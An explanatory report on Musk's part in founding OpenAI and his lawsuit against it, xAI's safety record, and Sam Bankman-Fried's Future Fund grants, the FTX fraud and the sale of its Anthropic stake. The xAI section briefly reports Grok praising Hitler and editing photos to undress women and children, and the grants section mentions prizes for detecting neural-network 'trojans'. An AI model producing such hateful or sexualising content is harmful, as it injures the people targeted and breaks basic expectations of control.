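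Musk did not provide all the money he had promised to guarantee OpenAI. The figure given at trial for his contribution was $38 million. OpenAI had earlier put it at less than $45 million, with more than $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune (2024). Even on those higher figures, the nonprofit raised only about an eighth or a seventh of the promised amount. However, in a text message that Musk's lawyers produced in court, Altman asked him for just $30 million over five years, and he gave more than that.

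The name OpenAI suggested that the laboratory would give its research away, and Musk later criticized it heavily for not doing so, but he had been less strict in private. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the released version, warned him that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results. Musk answered "Yup". People also dispute whether founding OpenAI sped up the AI race it was meant to restrain.

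### Who would be in charge

The founders soon found that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he guessed that hardware costing less than $10 billion could eventually produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking. The same month Greg Brockman, another co-founder, noted after a meeting that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. OpenAI (2024) published that message and much of the later correspondence. Musk had questioned the structure before the launch. In November 2015 he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it.

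In August an OpenAI system beat top players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step, and six weeks of negotiation followed. He wanted between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares and the job of chief executive. According to OpenAI, he said on one call that he didn't care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. His wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. on 15 September.

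OpenAI says Musk demanded "absolute control", though he wrote in his own email that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". Under his plan, the board would grow to 12 members, or more likely 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world, and he would appoint four of them. Four of 16 seats would give him 25 per cent influence, which he called his minimum comfort level.

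Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting, but on 20 September they sent Musk and Altman a message headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended now, and that he had shown during the talks how much control mattered to him. They shared his fear that DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, could create an AI dictatorship, and thought it would be foolish to build a company in which Musk could do the same. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why he was so keen to be chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motive.

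Musk answered within ten minutes that he had had enough. They could start something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for their start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

OpenAI says elsewhere that Musk withheld money during the talks and that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered the gap. Two days after the talks collapsed, Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis passed on Altman's report that "Holden", apparently Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, had disliked the plan for a company and might give substantially more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million. This is third-hand and Karnofsky had made no firm promise, but it suggests that at least one big funder thought keeping OpenAI a nonprofit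 was worth paying for.

By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead AI work at Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and using car sales to pay for research. Musk agreed and called Tesla the only path with any hope of matching Google. The team didn't want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board in February. In December he told OpenAI's leaders that without a dramatic change, its chance of staying relevant was 0 per cent, "not 1%", and that they should raise billions a year immediately or forget it.

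They roughly followed that advice. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that was controlled by the nonprofit and capped investors' returns. The company eventually took $13 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI had sent Musk the announcement in advance, and says his only comment was to ask it to make clear that he had no financial interest in the company. He declined several offers of shares.

### Musk v. OpenAI

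Musk first sued in a California state court in early 2024, dropped that case, and filed a new one in federal court in August. His central claim was that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and then used the charity to make themselves rich. The strongest evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In a line quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he wrote that if they told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and turned it into a company three months later, "then it was a lie". Brockman's stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion.

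In 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she thought it was "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, and she saw signs that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. But in January 2026 she found enough evidence to send the main claims to trial.

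The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April and lasted three weeks. Musk told the jury that the case was simple and that "it's not OK to steal a charity". Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, however good his intentions. He said Musk had abandoned them and broken his promises, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Musk admitted he had not read the fine print of a 2017 document setting out terms, and that Altman first replied "I believe so" when a lawyer asked whether he was an honest person.

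On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the questions about timing, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, whether its leaders had enriched themselves unjustly, or whether Musk's own attempts to hire away its staff counted against him. The jury was advisory, as Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft had all accepted in April, so the judge made the decision. She dismissed the claims that day, including the one against Microsoft, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, and adopted the verdict in a written order two days later. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) gives the fullest account of the verdict.

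The American Bazaar reports that the cut-off ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. Musk said he only realised what had happened in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. He testified that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from having it stolen. But he had known the outline of the plan for years. In March 2018 Zilis told him that Altman was working on a scheme to let large companies invest for a return of up to 50 times their money. Musk also saw the 2019 announcement before it was made public. The jurors did not say which evidence persuaded them.

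Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. By mid-August 2026 he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis. The judge had split the case, and a party normally cannot appeal until the court has resolved every claim. On 19 May Musk's lawyers asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost so that he could appeal at once, but she had not done so.

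In their remaining claims, Musk and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft tried to shut out competitors, for instance by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding them. In June the judge doubted whether these claims could stand, given the "fierce competition" in the industry, but asked for fuller arguments. In July she appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate the whole dispute. OpenAI has counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business, which Musk and xAI formally denied on 10 August.

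If Musk appeals, the jury's advisory verdict may help OpenAI less than it seems to. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. No court has yet decided whether founders can raise money for a charity and then build one of the world's most valuable companies out of it, the question that drew so many people to the trial. The trial also didn't examine whether OpenAI is safe. Each side accused the other of not caring enough about AI risk, but the judge excluded most of that evidence.

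With the jury out of the room, she called the trial "a gigantic irony", because Musk was warning about the dangers of a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit company "in the exact space".

### The pause letter and xAI

On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk signed it, as did Stuart Russell, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and eventually tens of thousands of others, but no major laboratory paused.

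Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, almost two weeks before the letter came out, although people usually say he founded it a few months after signing. He announced the company in July. A six-month pause would have held back the leading company while doing little harm to one with no model. Musk's signature is therefore weaker evidence of what he believed, but this doesn't discredit the letter, since most of the signatories had no AI company.

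When Musk launched xAI, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could but didn't think a pause was realistic, so he would try to build it well. His safety theory was that an AI whose main goal was to understand the universe would keep humanity around because people are interesting. This argument is weak because a scientist can find mice fascinating without giving them a good life. It also omits the hard part, which is how to give a system the goals its builders intend.

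xAI's chatbot, Grok, came out in November 2023. The company began as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a social purpose against profit. Nevada filings show that it had dropped that status by May 2024, soon after Musk first sued OpenAI for straying from its charitable purpose.

In August 2024 Musk backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models write and follow plans to prevent catastrophic harm. He said it was "a tough call" but that the state should probably pass it. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Musk's support is the best evidence that he still worried about AI risk after he entered the industry, because the law would also have covered xAI, which was building one of the world's largest computing clusters.

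### xAI's safety record

In May 2024 xAI joined 15 other companies in promising to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and said it would finish the framework within three months, but it took six.

In July 2025, after xAI changed Grok's instructions, the chatbot praised Hitler on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised. A day after the posts, the company launched its next model, Grok 4, without the safety report that rivals usually publish with a new system. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, which released the report in August. Around the new year, X users discovered that Grok would edit photographs to undress women and, in some cases, children. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened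 investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot.

None of these failures was a catastrophe, but they were failures of the basic control that more serious safety work depends on. A company could in principle moderate a chatbot badly and still take great care over worse dangers, but outside assessors did not find that care at xAI. The Future of Life Institute, which Musk's $10 million had helped to establish, graded the leading AI companies twice in 2025 and gave xAI a D both times, below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

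xAI has been choosy about regulation. In 2025 it signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general AI models but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It has also challenged a California law that makes AI companies disclose what they train their models on. A district court refused to suspend that law, and the state has asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to uphold the decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The pattern is consistent with what Musk says he believes, since his warnings have always been about catastrophe and not about the ownership of training data. It is also convenient, because disclosure would help competitors and people with copyright claims.

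In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion, and the combined business, which also uses the name SpaceXAI, went public in June. In 2017, when Musk wanted to buy a chip company through Tesla, Sutskever and Brockman objected that Tesla's duty to maximize shareholder returns was not the same as OpenAI's mission. The same objection applies to SpaceX. Musk now develops AI in the kind of company that he argued in his lawsuit was wrong for OpenAI, although xAI, unlike OpenAI, never raised donations as a charity.

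### Fear, control or rivalry

People commonly explain Musk's conduct by saying that he sincerely fears AI, that he wants to control it, or that he is trying to beat a competitor. Fear best fits his actions in 2015, the desire for control fits those in 2017 and 2018, and rivalry fits most of what he has done to OpenAI since 2023.

Musk was worried about AI before he had an AI company to promote. He gave $10 million to academics who had nothing to sell him, and he described his stress about DeepMind in a private email, where he had no public to impress. He later turned down shares in OpenAI that would now be worth a great deal. At trial he asked for damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm rather than himself, although he also wanted Altman off the board, which would have suited xAI. These actions, and his support for SB 1047, are hard to explain if his talk of safety was always a sales pitch.

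Musk, though, largely feared that the wrong person would own the technology. In April 2016 he wrote that AI should not be "controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why he had helped create OpenAI. Seventeen months later he was asking for a majority of the shares. The two positions are partly consistent, because someone who thinks that bad ownership is the main danger, and who trusts himself more than the alternatives, will see his own control as a safety measure. Musk planned a board on which he would eventually hold a quarter of the influence, which suggests that he didn't see himself as a dictator. But Sutskever and Brockman were right to answer that if a structure allows one person to keep control, everyone else is relying on him not to change his mind.

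The same wish may explain his $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI in February 2025. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the bid came up during his cross-examination. He could have made it to restore the charity or, as a competitor, to own or disrupt the market leader.

The other lawsuits are easier to interpret because they are ordinary disputes between competitors and have little to do with AI safety. xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI's staff. A judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced an engineer to take them, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, but that appeal has nothing to do with the charity. xAI is also suing OpenAI in Texas over the inclusion of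 ChatGPT in Apple's devices, and Apple has already settled.

Two days before the Oakland trial, Musk texted Brockman to ask about a settlement, and Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. Musk replied that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America", according to an OpenAI court filing described in Reuters' *Musk sought settlement with OpenAI before Oakland trial, filing shows* (2026). The reply sounds more like a grudge than a business plan or a concern for humanity. Personal resentment probably deserves more weight than the usual explanations give it, though it has no bearing on whether his complaint about the charity was right.

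xAI's safety record is the hardest evidence for Musk's defenders to explain. If he built the company because he thought the others were too careless, it should have been at least as careful as they were, but judging by the public evidence, it has been less careful. He can reply that a more cautious xAI would fall behind and leave AI to people he trusts less. Altman made much the same argument to him about Google in May 2015, and every company in the race can use it.

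## What did Sam Bankman-Fried fund, and what became of the money?

Musk was already rich when he started paying for AI safety research, but Sam Bankman-Fried went into finance to earn money to give away, a plan that effective altruists call earning to give. He got the idea in 2012 over lunch with William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism. Bankman-Fried was then a 20-year-old physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who cared mostly about animal welfare, and MacAskill suggested that he could do more for animals by earning a lot and donating it than by working for a charity.

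The argument compares taking a job with what would happen if someone else took it. A charity that loses one good applicant can usually hire another who is nearly as good, so taking the job adds only the difference between them. A trading firm can also replace an applicant, but the replacement will probably keep the salary. A trader who gives away half of a large income can therefore pay for several charity workers whom nobody else would have hired. Kahn noted in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022) that MacAskill had also written that people should not cause harm now for the sake of a greater good later.

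Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street in 2014 and gave away a large part of his pay. In 2017 he left, worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and founded Alameda Research. He founded FTX in 2019. His fortune at one point exceeded $22 billion, by Kahn's account, and he had committed to giving all of it away over time.

### The Future Fund

Bankman-Fried funded causes such as AI mainly through the Future Fund, which the FTX Foundation launched on 28 February 2022. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), Beckstead and colleagues promised to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle spend up to $1 billion. The $100 million minimum was ten times Musk's 2015 gift.

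Four people ran the FTX Future Fund at first. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, was chief executive, and the others were MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit joined within a few months. Most of the FTX Foundation's money came from Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, three of his closest colleagues, who later pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against him.

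When a reader asked how the fund would differ from Open Philanthropy, Beckstead said the two had a "very similar" view of the world. He hoped new ways of finding projects would turn up ones that nobody would otherwise have started. The team tried two of these methods straight away.

The first was an open call. For three weeks, anyone could apply for any amount to fund a project that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. More than 1,700 applications arrived.

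The second was regranting, which means giving chosen people a budget to make grants on a donor's behalf. The Future Fund started with 21 regrantors and soon had more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. A regrantor found a person or project and recommended a grant. The staff then checked for conflicts of interest and possible harm, and typically approved the grant within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how good the grants looked. It kept their names secret, which spared them a flood of requests but made it hard for outsiders to see whether anyone was funding friends.

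Staff also made grants of their own. The figures below come from *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022), in which Beckstead and colleagues reviewed the first four months. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
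| Staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

The team liked regranting best. They thought they would have missed most of the opportunities it funded, and each dollar took less than half as much staff time as in the open call. But more than half of the regrantors had not made a single grant by June. The open call disappointed the team because few entrepreneurs from outside their circle proposed new organisations. The call's three weeks were perhaps too short for anyone with a full-time job to plan one.

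These were the team's opinions of its own work, based on little evidence so early on. It planned to review regranting properly in the autumn, when the six-month trial ended. FTX failed a few weeks after the trial's end.

### How much did it really give?

Published totals for the fund range from about $100 million to $160 million, mostly because they are from different dates. By mid-2022 the team had made about $132 million in grants and investments and expected to make roughly $25 million more soon. The resulting total of $157 million is consistent with the $160 million in awards that the fund reported as of 1 September, the figure Kahn used. The low figure comes from the EA Forum's *Future Fund* page, which cites the fund's online grant lists. These covered only public grants and so may have been incomplete.

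These figures count awards, and the fund paid out less than it awarded. It offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems, but the site's trustees turned the money down after their own checks. Other grantees were waiting for later instalments when FTX collapsed. The fund reached its $100 million target in awards within about four months but never came close to $1 billion.

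Large grants also made up most of the money. In June, 41 grants of at least $500,000 accounted for $109 million of the $132 million, while the 119 smallest shared about $2 million. Some of the largest went to organisations close to the people in charge. Kahn reported $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that listed both Beckstead and MacAskill as advisers. In a small movement, the people who know a field best often have ties to the organisations in it, but a fund with five staff had few people who could judge those grants independently.

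### What went to AI

The fund made more grants for AI than for any other subject, but more of the money went to effective altruism itself ($34 million) and to protection against pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million). AI accounted for 29 per cent of the grants and 15 per cent of the money. The average AI grant was about $260,000, compared with $1 million for the pandemic group.

The research company Ought got $5 million for Elicit, a research assistant that runs on a language model. The aim was to learn how people could supervise an AI's reasoning step by step rather than judge only its final answer. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, got $1.5 million to work on alignment theory with his students. Up to $490,000 went to a nine-week summer course in machine learning and safety for as many as 100 students, and up to $250,000 went to repeating a well-known survey that asked AI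 researchers when machines would outperform people.

Many grants were far smaller. A regrantor could pay one person $37,500 to do safety research, or offer a student a few thousand dollars for a summer project. A $50,000 grant provided prizes for detecting "trojans", hidden triggers that make a neural network suddenly change its behaviour. Regrantors, whose names the public didn't know, decided where more than half of the AI money went, compared with under a quarter of the money overall. In September the fund added an essay prize on the future of AI.

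The grants were also much smaller than his investment in the AI industry. FTX and Alameda put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, according to Minfin's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026). That is 25 times what the Future Fund had awarded for AI by June 2022.

### Politics and Twitter

Bankman-Fried's political spending focused on preventing pandemics. His brother Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that lobbied Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars on prevention. Bankman-Fried also financed Protect Our Future, a super PAC that backed candidates who took the issue seriously.

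Protect Our Future spent the most on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in the 2022 Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon. Flynn came from the effective altruism movement and had worked on AI policy and pandemic preparedness. The group spent more than $10 million supporting him, an extraordinary sum for a House primary, and rival candidates joined together to attack the spending. Flynn quickly became well known, but mostly as the candidate of a cryptocurrency billionaire. In May he finished second to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, with about half her share of the vote.

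Some of the giving was secret. Singh testified that he had signed blank cheques, which helped conceal that political donations came from FTX customers' money. Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, gave more than $20 million to Republicans and later pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful contributions. Prosecutors said the donations totalled more than $100 million in customer funds. They dropped a separate campaign finance charge against Bankman-Fried because the Bahamas, where he lived, had not agreed to extradite him for it.

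In March 2022, while Musk was complaining publicly about Twitter, MacAskill tried to connect him with Bankman-Fried. MacAskill texted Musk that his "collaborator" had long been interested in buying and improving the company. Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money". MacAskill put his wealth at $24 billion and passed on Bankman-Fried's estimate that he could easily contribute between $1 billion and $3 billion, and perhaps as much as $15 billion with borrowing. Musk then asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!"

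The messages became public through Twitter's lawsuit against Musk. Bankman-Fried did not join the purchase, but the introduction shows how much MacAskill's role had grown in the ten years since that lunch. He was now helping to give away Bankman-Fried's money and recommending him to Musk.

### How the fraud worked

An exchange is supposed to hold its customers' money and coins until they trade or withdraw them. Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and Alameda, and he used FTX customers' deposits to pay for Alameda's trades, loans and investments. The appeal ruling, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), sets out the trial evidence for each stage.

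FTX at first had trouble getting bank accounts, so many customers sent dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled. Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, testified that some of the money customers thought they had put into FTX "went into Alameda's bank account instead". Customers still saw the correct balance, but Alameda held the cash and could spend it.

FTX's software then let Alameda take more. Ordinary customers who borrowed on the exchange had to put up collateral, which the system sold if its value fell too far. Wang said he and Bankman-Fried had written "special privileges" into the code that let Alameda withdraw unlimited amounts and gave it a $65 billion line of credit. Alameda had a legitimate reason for some credit because it was FTX's main market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so others can trade. But customers had not agreed to finance its losses, and Bankman-Fried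 was publicly telling them that FTX did not invest their assets.

Alameda also borrowed from outside lenders, partly against FTT, a token FTX had created that gave holders discounts on trading. FTT was terrible collateral because its price depended on confidence in FTX, so it would lose its value just when Alameda most needed it. Alameda also owned so much FTT that it could never have sold the whole holding near the market price.

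The scheme came under strain when cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022. Alameda's assets minus its debts fell from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion by June 2022, and lenders asked for their money back. Ellison, who by then ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay them with FTX customers' funds and had her send one lender a false balance sheet. The repayments rescued professional lenders, who had chosen to take a risk on Alameda, at the expense of customers who had not agreed to that risk.

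On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, which showed that FTT was its largest single asset. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that his company would sell its FTT. FTT's price collapsed and customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX. Bankman-Fried tweeted, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine," but later deleted the tweet. FTX could not pay everyone, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy.

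A bank can also fail in a run, because it lends out its deposits and can't call in all the loans at once. Bankman-Fried has relied on that comparison ever since. But a bank's customers know that it lends out their money, regulators oversee it, and insurance protects their deposits. Bankman-Fried had assured FTX's customers that their money was still there.

### The verdict and the losses

Bankman-Fried testified at his 2023 trial that he had not defrauded anyone and had learned only in October 2022 that Alameda owed FTX $8 billion. He said he thought even then that Alameda's assets exceeded its debts, including what it owed FTX, by $10 billion. He said his biggest mistake was not having a risk management team.

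The prosecution's witnesses made this hard to believe. Singh, FTX's head of engineering, said that Bankman-Fried was "unsurprised" to learn that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from FTX. Can Sun, FTX's top lawyer, said that Bankman-Fried had asked him for legal justifications for the missing money and was "not surprised at all" to hear that the facts supported none of them. Cooperating witnesses have a reason to please prosecutors, since they hope for shorter sentences, but these witnesses' accounts agreed with one another. An Alameda engineer also testified about a secretly recorded meeting, held before anyone faced charges, at which Ellison had told staff much the same thing.

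In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts, two of wire fraud and five of conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024 and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. According to Protos, the court found that investors in FTX had lost $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion, besides the customers' losses of more than $8 billion. Protos gives Bankman-Fried's projected release date as 2044.

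### Grants that had to go back

The Future Fund's staff resigned in the week of the collapse. They said they had "fundamental questions" about the business that had paid for their work, and that they expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its grants. MacAskill wrote that he did not know which was stronger, his rage at Bankman-Fried or his self-hatred for falling for the deception.

Grantees lost awards that had not yet been paid. For example, Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried brothers' family foundation, had granted the investigative newsroom ProPublica $5 million for reporting on pandemics. ProPublica had received one instalment when it learned that the payments due in 2023 and 2024 were on hold. It could draw on other donors, but a researcher who had left a job relying on a one-year grant was in a much worse position.

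Grantees that had already received their money risked a clawback, in which a bankrupt company's estate recovers money the company paid out before it failed. US law lets an estate pursue payments that an insolvent company made without getting fair value in return, even if the recipient knew nothing of any fraud. Someone who sold the company a product in good faith can usually keep the payment, but a charity has normally given nothing in return, so the estate can pursue a grant even after the charity has spent it.

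Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects, made the largest known settlement among these groups. In December 2023 it announced it would pay the estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a small AI safety nonprofit, volunteered soon after the collapse to return its $1.25 million grant, saying the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

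Other cases took longer. The estate sought about $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the rationalist website LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, and the two sides eventually settled. In October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court to order the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, to hand over records about $6.5 million it had received in the months before the collapse. The estate also wrote to politicians and political committees, asking them to return donations they had received.

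Clawbacks hurt the charities far more than they helped FTX's customers. The Effective Ventures settlement was large enough to affect every project the charity hosted, yet it came to less than 0.2 per cent of what the estate planned to pay creditors. The customers still had a better claim to the money than any grantee, however useful the grantee's work was. But AI safety groups had to keep cash in reserve or hire lawyers for a year or more after losing their biggest new donor.

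Anthropic kept its $500 million because it had sold shares in return, and the estate kept the shares. The bankruptcy therefore left a company building advanced AI in a safer position than the nonprofits studying the technology's risks.

### What customers got back

In October 2024 the court approved a plan to return between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion to creditors. FTX estimated that most customers would receive at least 118 per cent of their claims, and payments began in early 2025. Exame's *Magnata fundador da FTX pede que Suprema Corte dos EUA revise sua* (2026) reports that many classes of customers had recovered their claims in full by September 2026.

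The percentage is correct but makes the recovery look better than it was, because the plan valued every claim in dollars at the prices of November 2022, near the bottom of the market. A customer who held one bitcoin at FTX had a claim of about $16,900, so a payment of 118 per cent came to roughly $19,900. By the time the court approved the plan, one bitcoin cost more than $60,000, and the payment was enough to buy only about a third of one.

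The estate could pay so much largely because it held cryptocurrency and start-up shares that rose in value after 2022. Customers got a fixed dollar sum with interest, but they had lost the chance to hold their own coins while prices rose.

### The Anthropic shares

The best known of those start-up investments was Anthropic. FTX and Alameda paid $500 million for about 13.6 per cent of the company. Anthropic then raised more money by issuing new shares to other investors, which diluted FTX's stake to about 7.8 per cent by early 2024. FTX still had the same number of shares, but they made up a smaller part of the company.

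According to Minfin, the estate sold about 29.5 million shares for $884 million in March 2024 and the remaining 15 million or so for more than $450 million in May and June. Both sales work out at about $30 a share, compared with the roughly $11 FTX had paid. In total the estate received about $1.34 billion, a profit of some $840 million.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Estimates of what FTX's stake would be worth now vary widely, mainly because of different assumptions about dilution.

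| Calculation | Treatment of dilution since 2024 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Actual sale in 2024 | Does not apply | $1.34 billion |
| FTX's shares at the first day's closing price, $97.17 | Included | $43.3 billion |
| 7.84% of a company worth $1.5 trillion | Ignored | $117.6 billion |
| 8% of a company worth $2 trillion | Ignored | $160 billion |

The $43.3 billion estimate is the best of these. It multiplies the number of shares FTX would have held by a market price. Issuing new shares to other people does not change that number, so the estimate already accounts for later dilution, although Minfin says it does not. The estimate implies about 445 million shares, ten times as many as the estate sold, so it must count each old share as ten, as after a ten-for-one split.

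The larger figures come from applying a 2024 percentage to a much later valuation. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) gives the $117.6 billion figure and says it is an estimate before later dilution. newmoney's *Σαμ Μπάνκμαν Φριντ* gives the $160 billion as a hypothetical. Anthropic has sold many shares since 2024, so neither figure is realistic. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, $43.3 billion would be about 2.9 per cent of the company, well under half of FTX's old percentage.

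Even $43.3 billion is only a value on paper. Early shareholders often cannot sell right after a listing, and selling that many shares at once would have pushed the price down.

Still, it is more than two and a half times the most that the estate planned to pay all its creditors. With hindsight, the estate sold too early. But its job was to turn assets into cash for people who had already waited more than a year, and it had an offer of nearly three times what FTX had paid. Holding on would have meant risking customers' repayments on a single private start-up. The buyers, who included Jane Street and funds linked to Abu Dhabi, could afford that risk. Shortly before the listing, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported how much the buyers stood to gain.

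### Why the gain does not undo the fraud

Bankman-Fried's appeal of his conviction relied heavily on investments like the Anthropic stake. He argued that FTX and Alameda were short of cash in November 2022 but had enough assets to repay everyone eventually, and that Kaplan had wrongly stopped him from proving it to the jury. He valued the stake at between $1 billion and $1.4 billion, according to Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried's bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction*.

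On 12 June 2026 three appeal judges unanimously rejected the argument. Parker, who wrote the opinion, relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision. Under *Kousisis*, a person commits fraud by using an important lie to get someone to hand over money or property, whether or not he means to leave the victim poorer. The crime is complete when the victim loses control of the money. FTX's customers "were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money to Alameda", Parker wrote, even if he sincerely meant to return it. It was "irrelevant" whether the things he bought with the money later rose in value.

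The rule also makes sense outside the courtroom. Customers unknowingly carried the whole risk of Alameda's investments, including the one in Anthropic, and nobody had offered them a share of the profits. At the sentencing, Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence because he can pay it back.

The gain was also too small to show that FTX had been financially sound all along. The estate's $1.34 billion from Anthropic covered about a sixth of what customers had lost and less than a tenth of what the plan set out to pay. The money also arrived in 2024, more than a year after customers had asked for theirs in November 2022.

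Bankman-Fried has a better point about the fairness of the trial. He says the judge let prosecutors suggest customers had lost their money for good but did not let him show that they would get it back. If a loss is legally irrelevant, there is a reasonable case that neither side should talk about it. Parker assumed, without deciding, that prosecutors had gone too far, and held that it would have made no difference because the other evidence was overwhelming. He also noted that Bankman-Fried had been able to tell the jury he believed Alameda's assets exceeded its debts.

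Bankman-Fried took this complaint to the Supreme Court in September 2026, asking the justices to decide when, if ever, a court may admit evidence about victims' losses in a case where those losses do not matter to guilt. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) reports that he also calls the $11 billion forfeiture an excessive fine, a claim the appeals court had rejected. The Supreme Court takes only a tiny share of such cases.

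His separate request for a new trial has already failed. He filed it without a lawyer and said he had found new witnesses. On 28 April 2026 Kaplan ruled that none of them was new, since Bankman-Fried had known all three well before the trial and had not tried to make them testify, according to ABC News' *Judge denies Sam Bankman-Fried new trial after financial fraud conviction* (2026). Kaplan called the motion part of Bankman-Fried's plan to rescue his reputation, which he had written down before his indictment. Bankman-Fried had tried to withdraw the motion, saying Kaplan would not be fair, but Kaplan refused to let him, as Bloomberg reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026).

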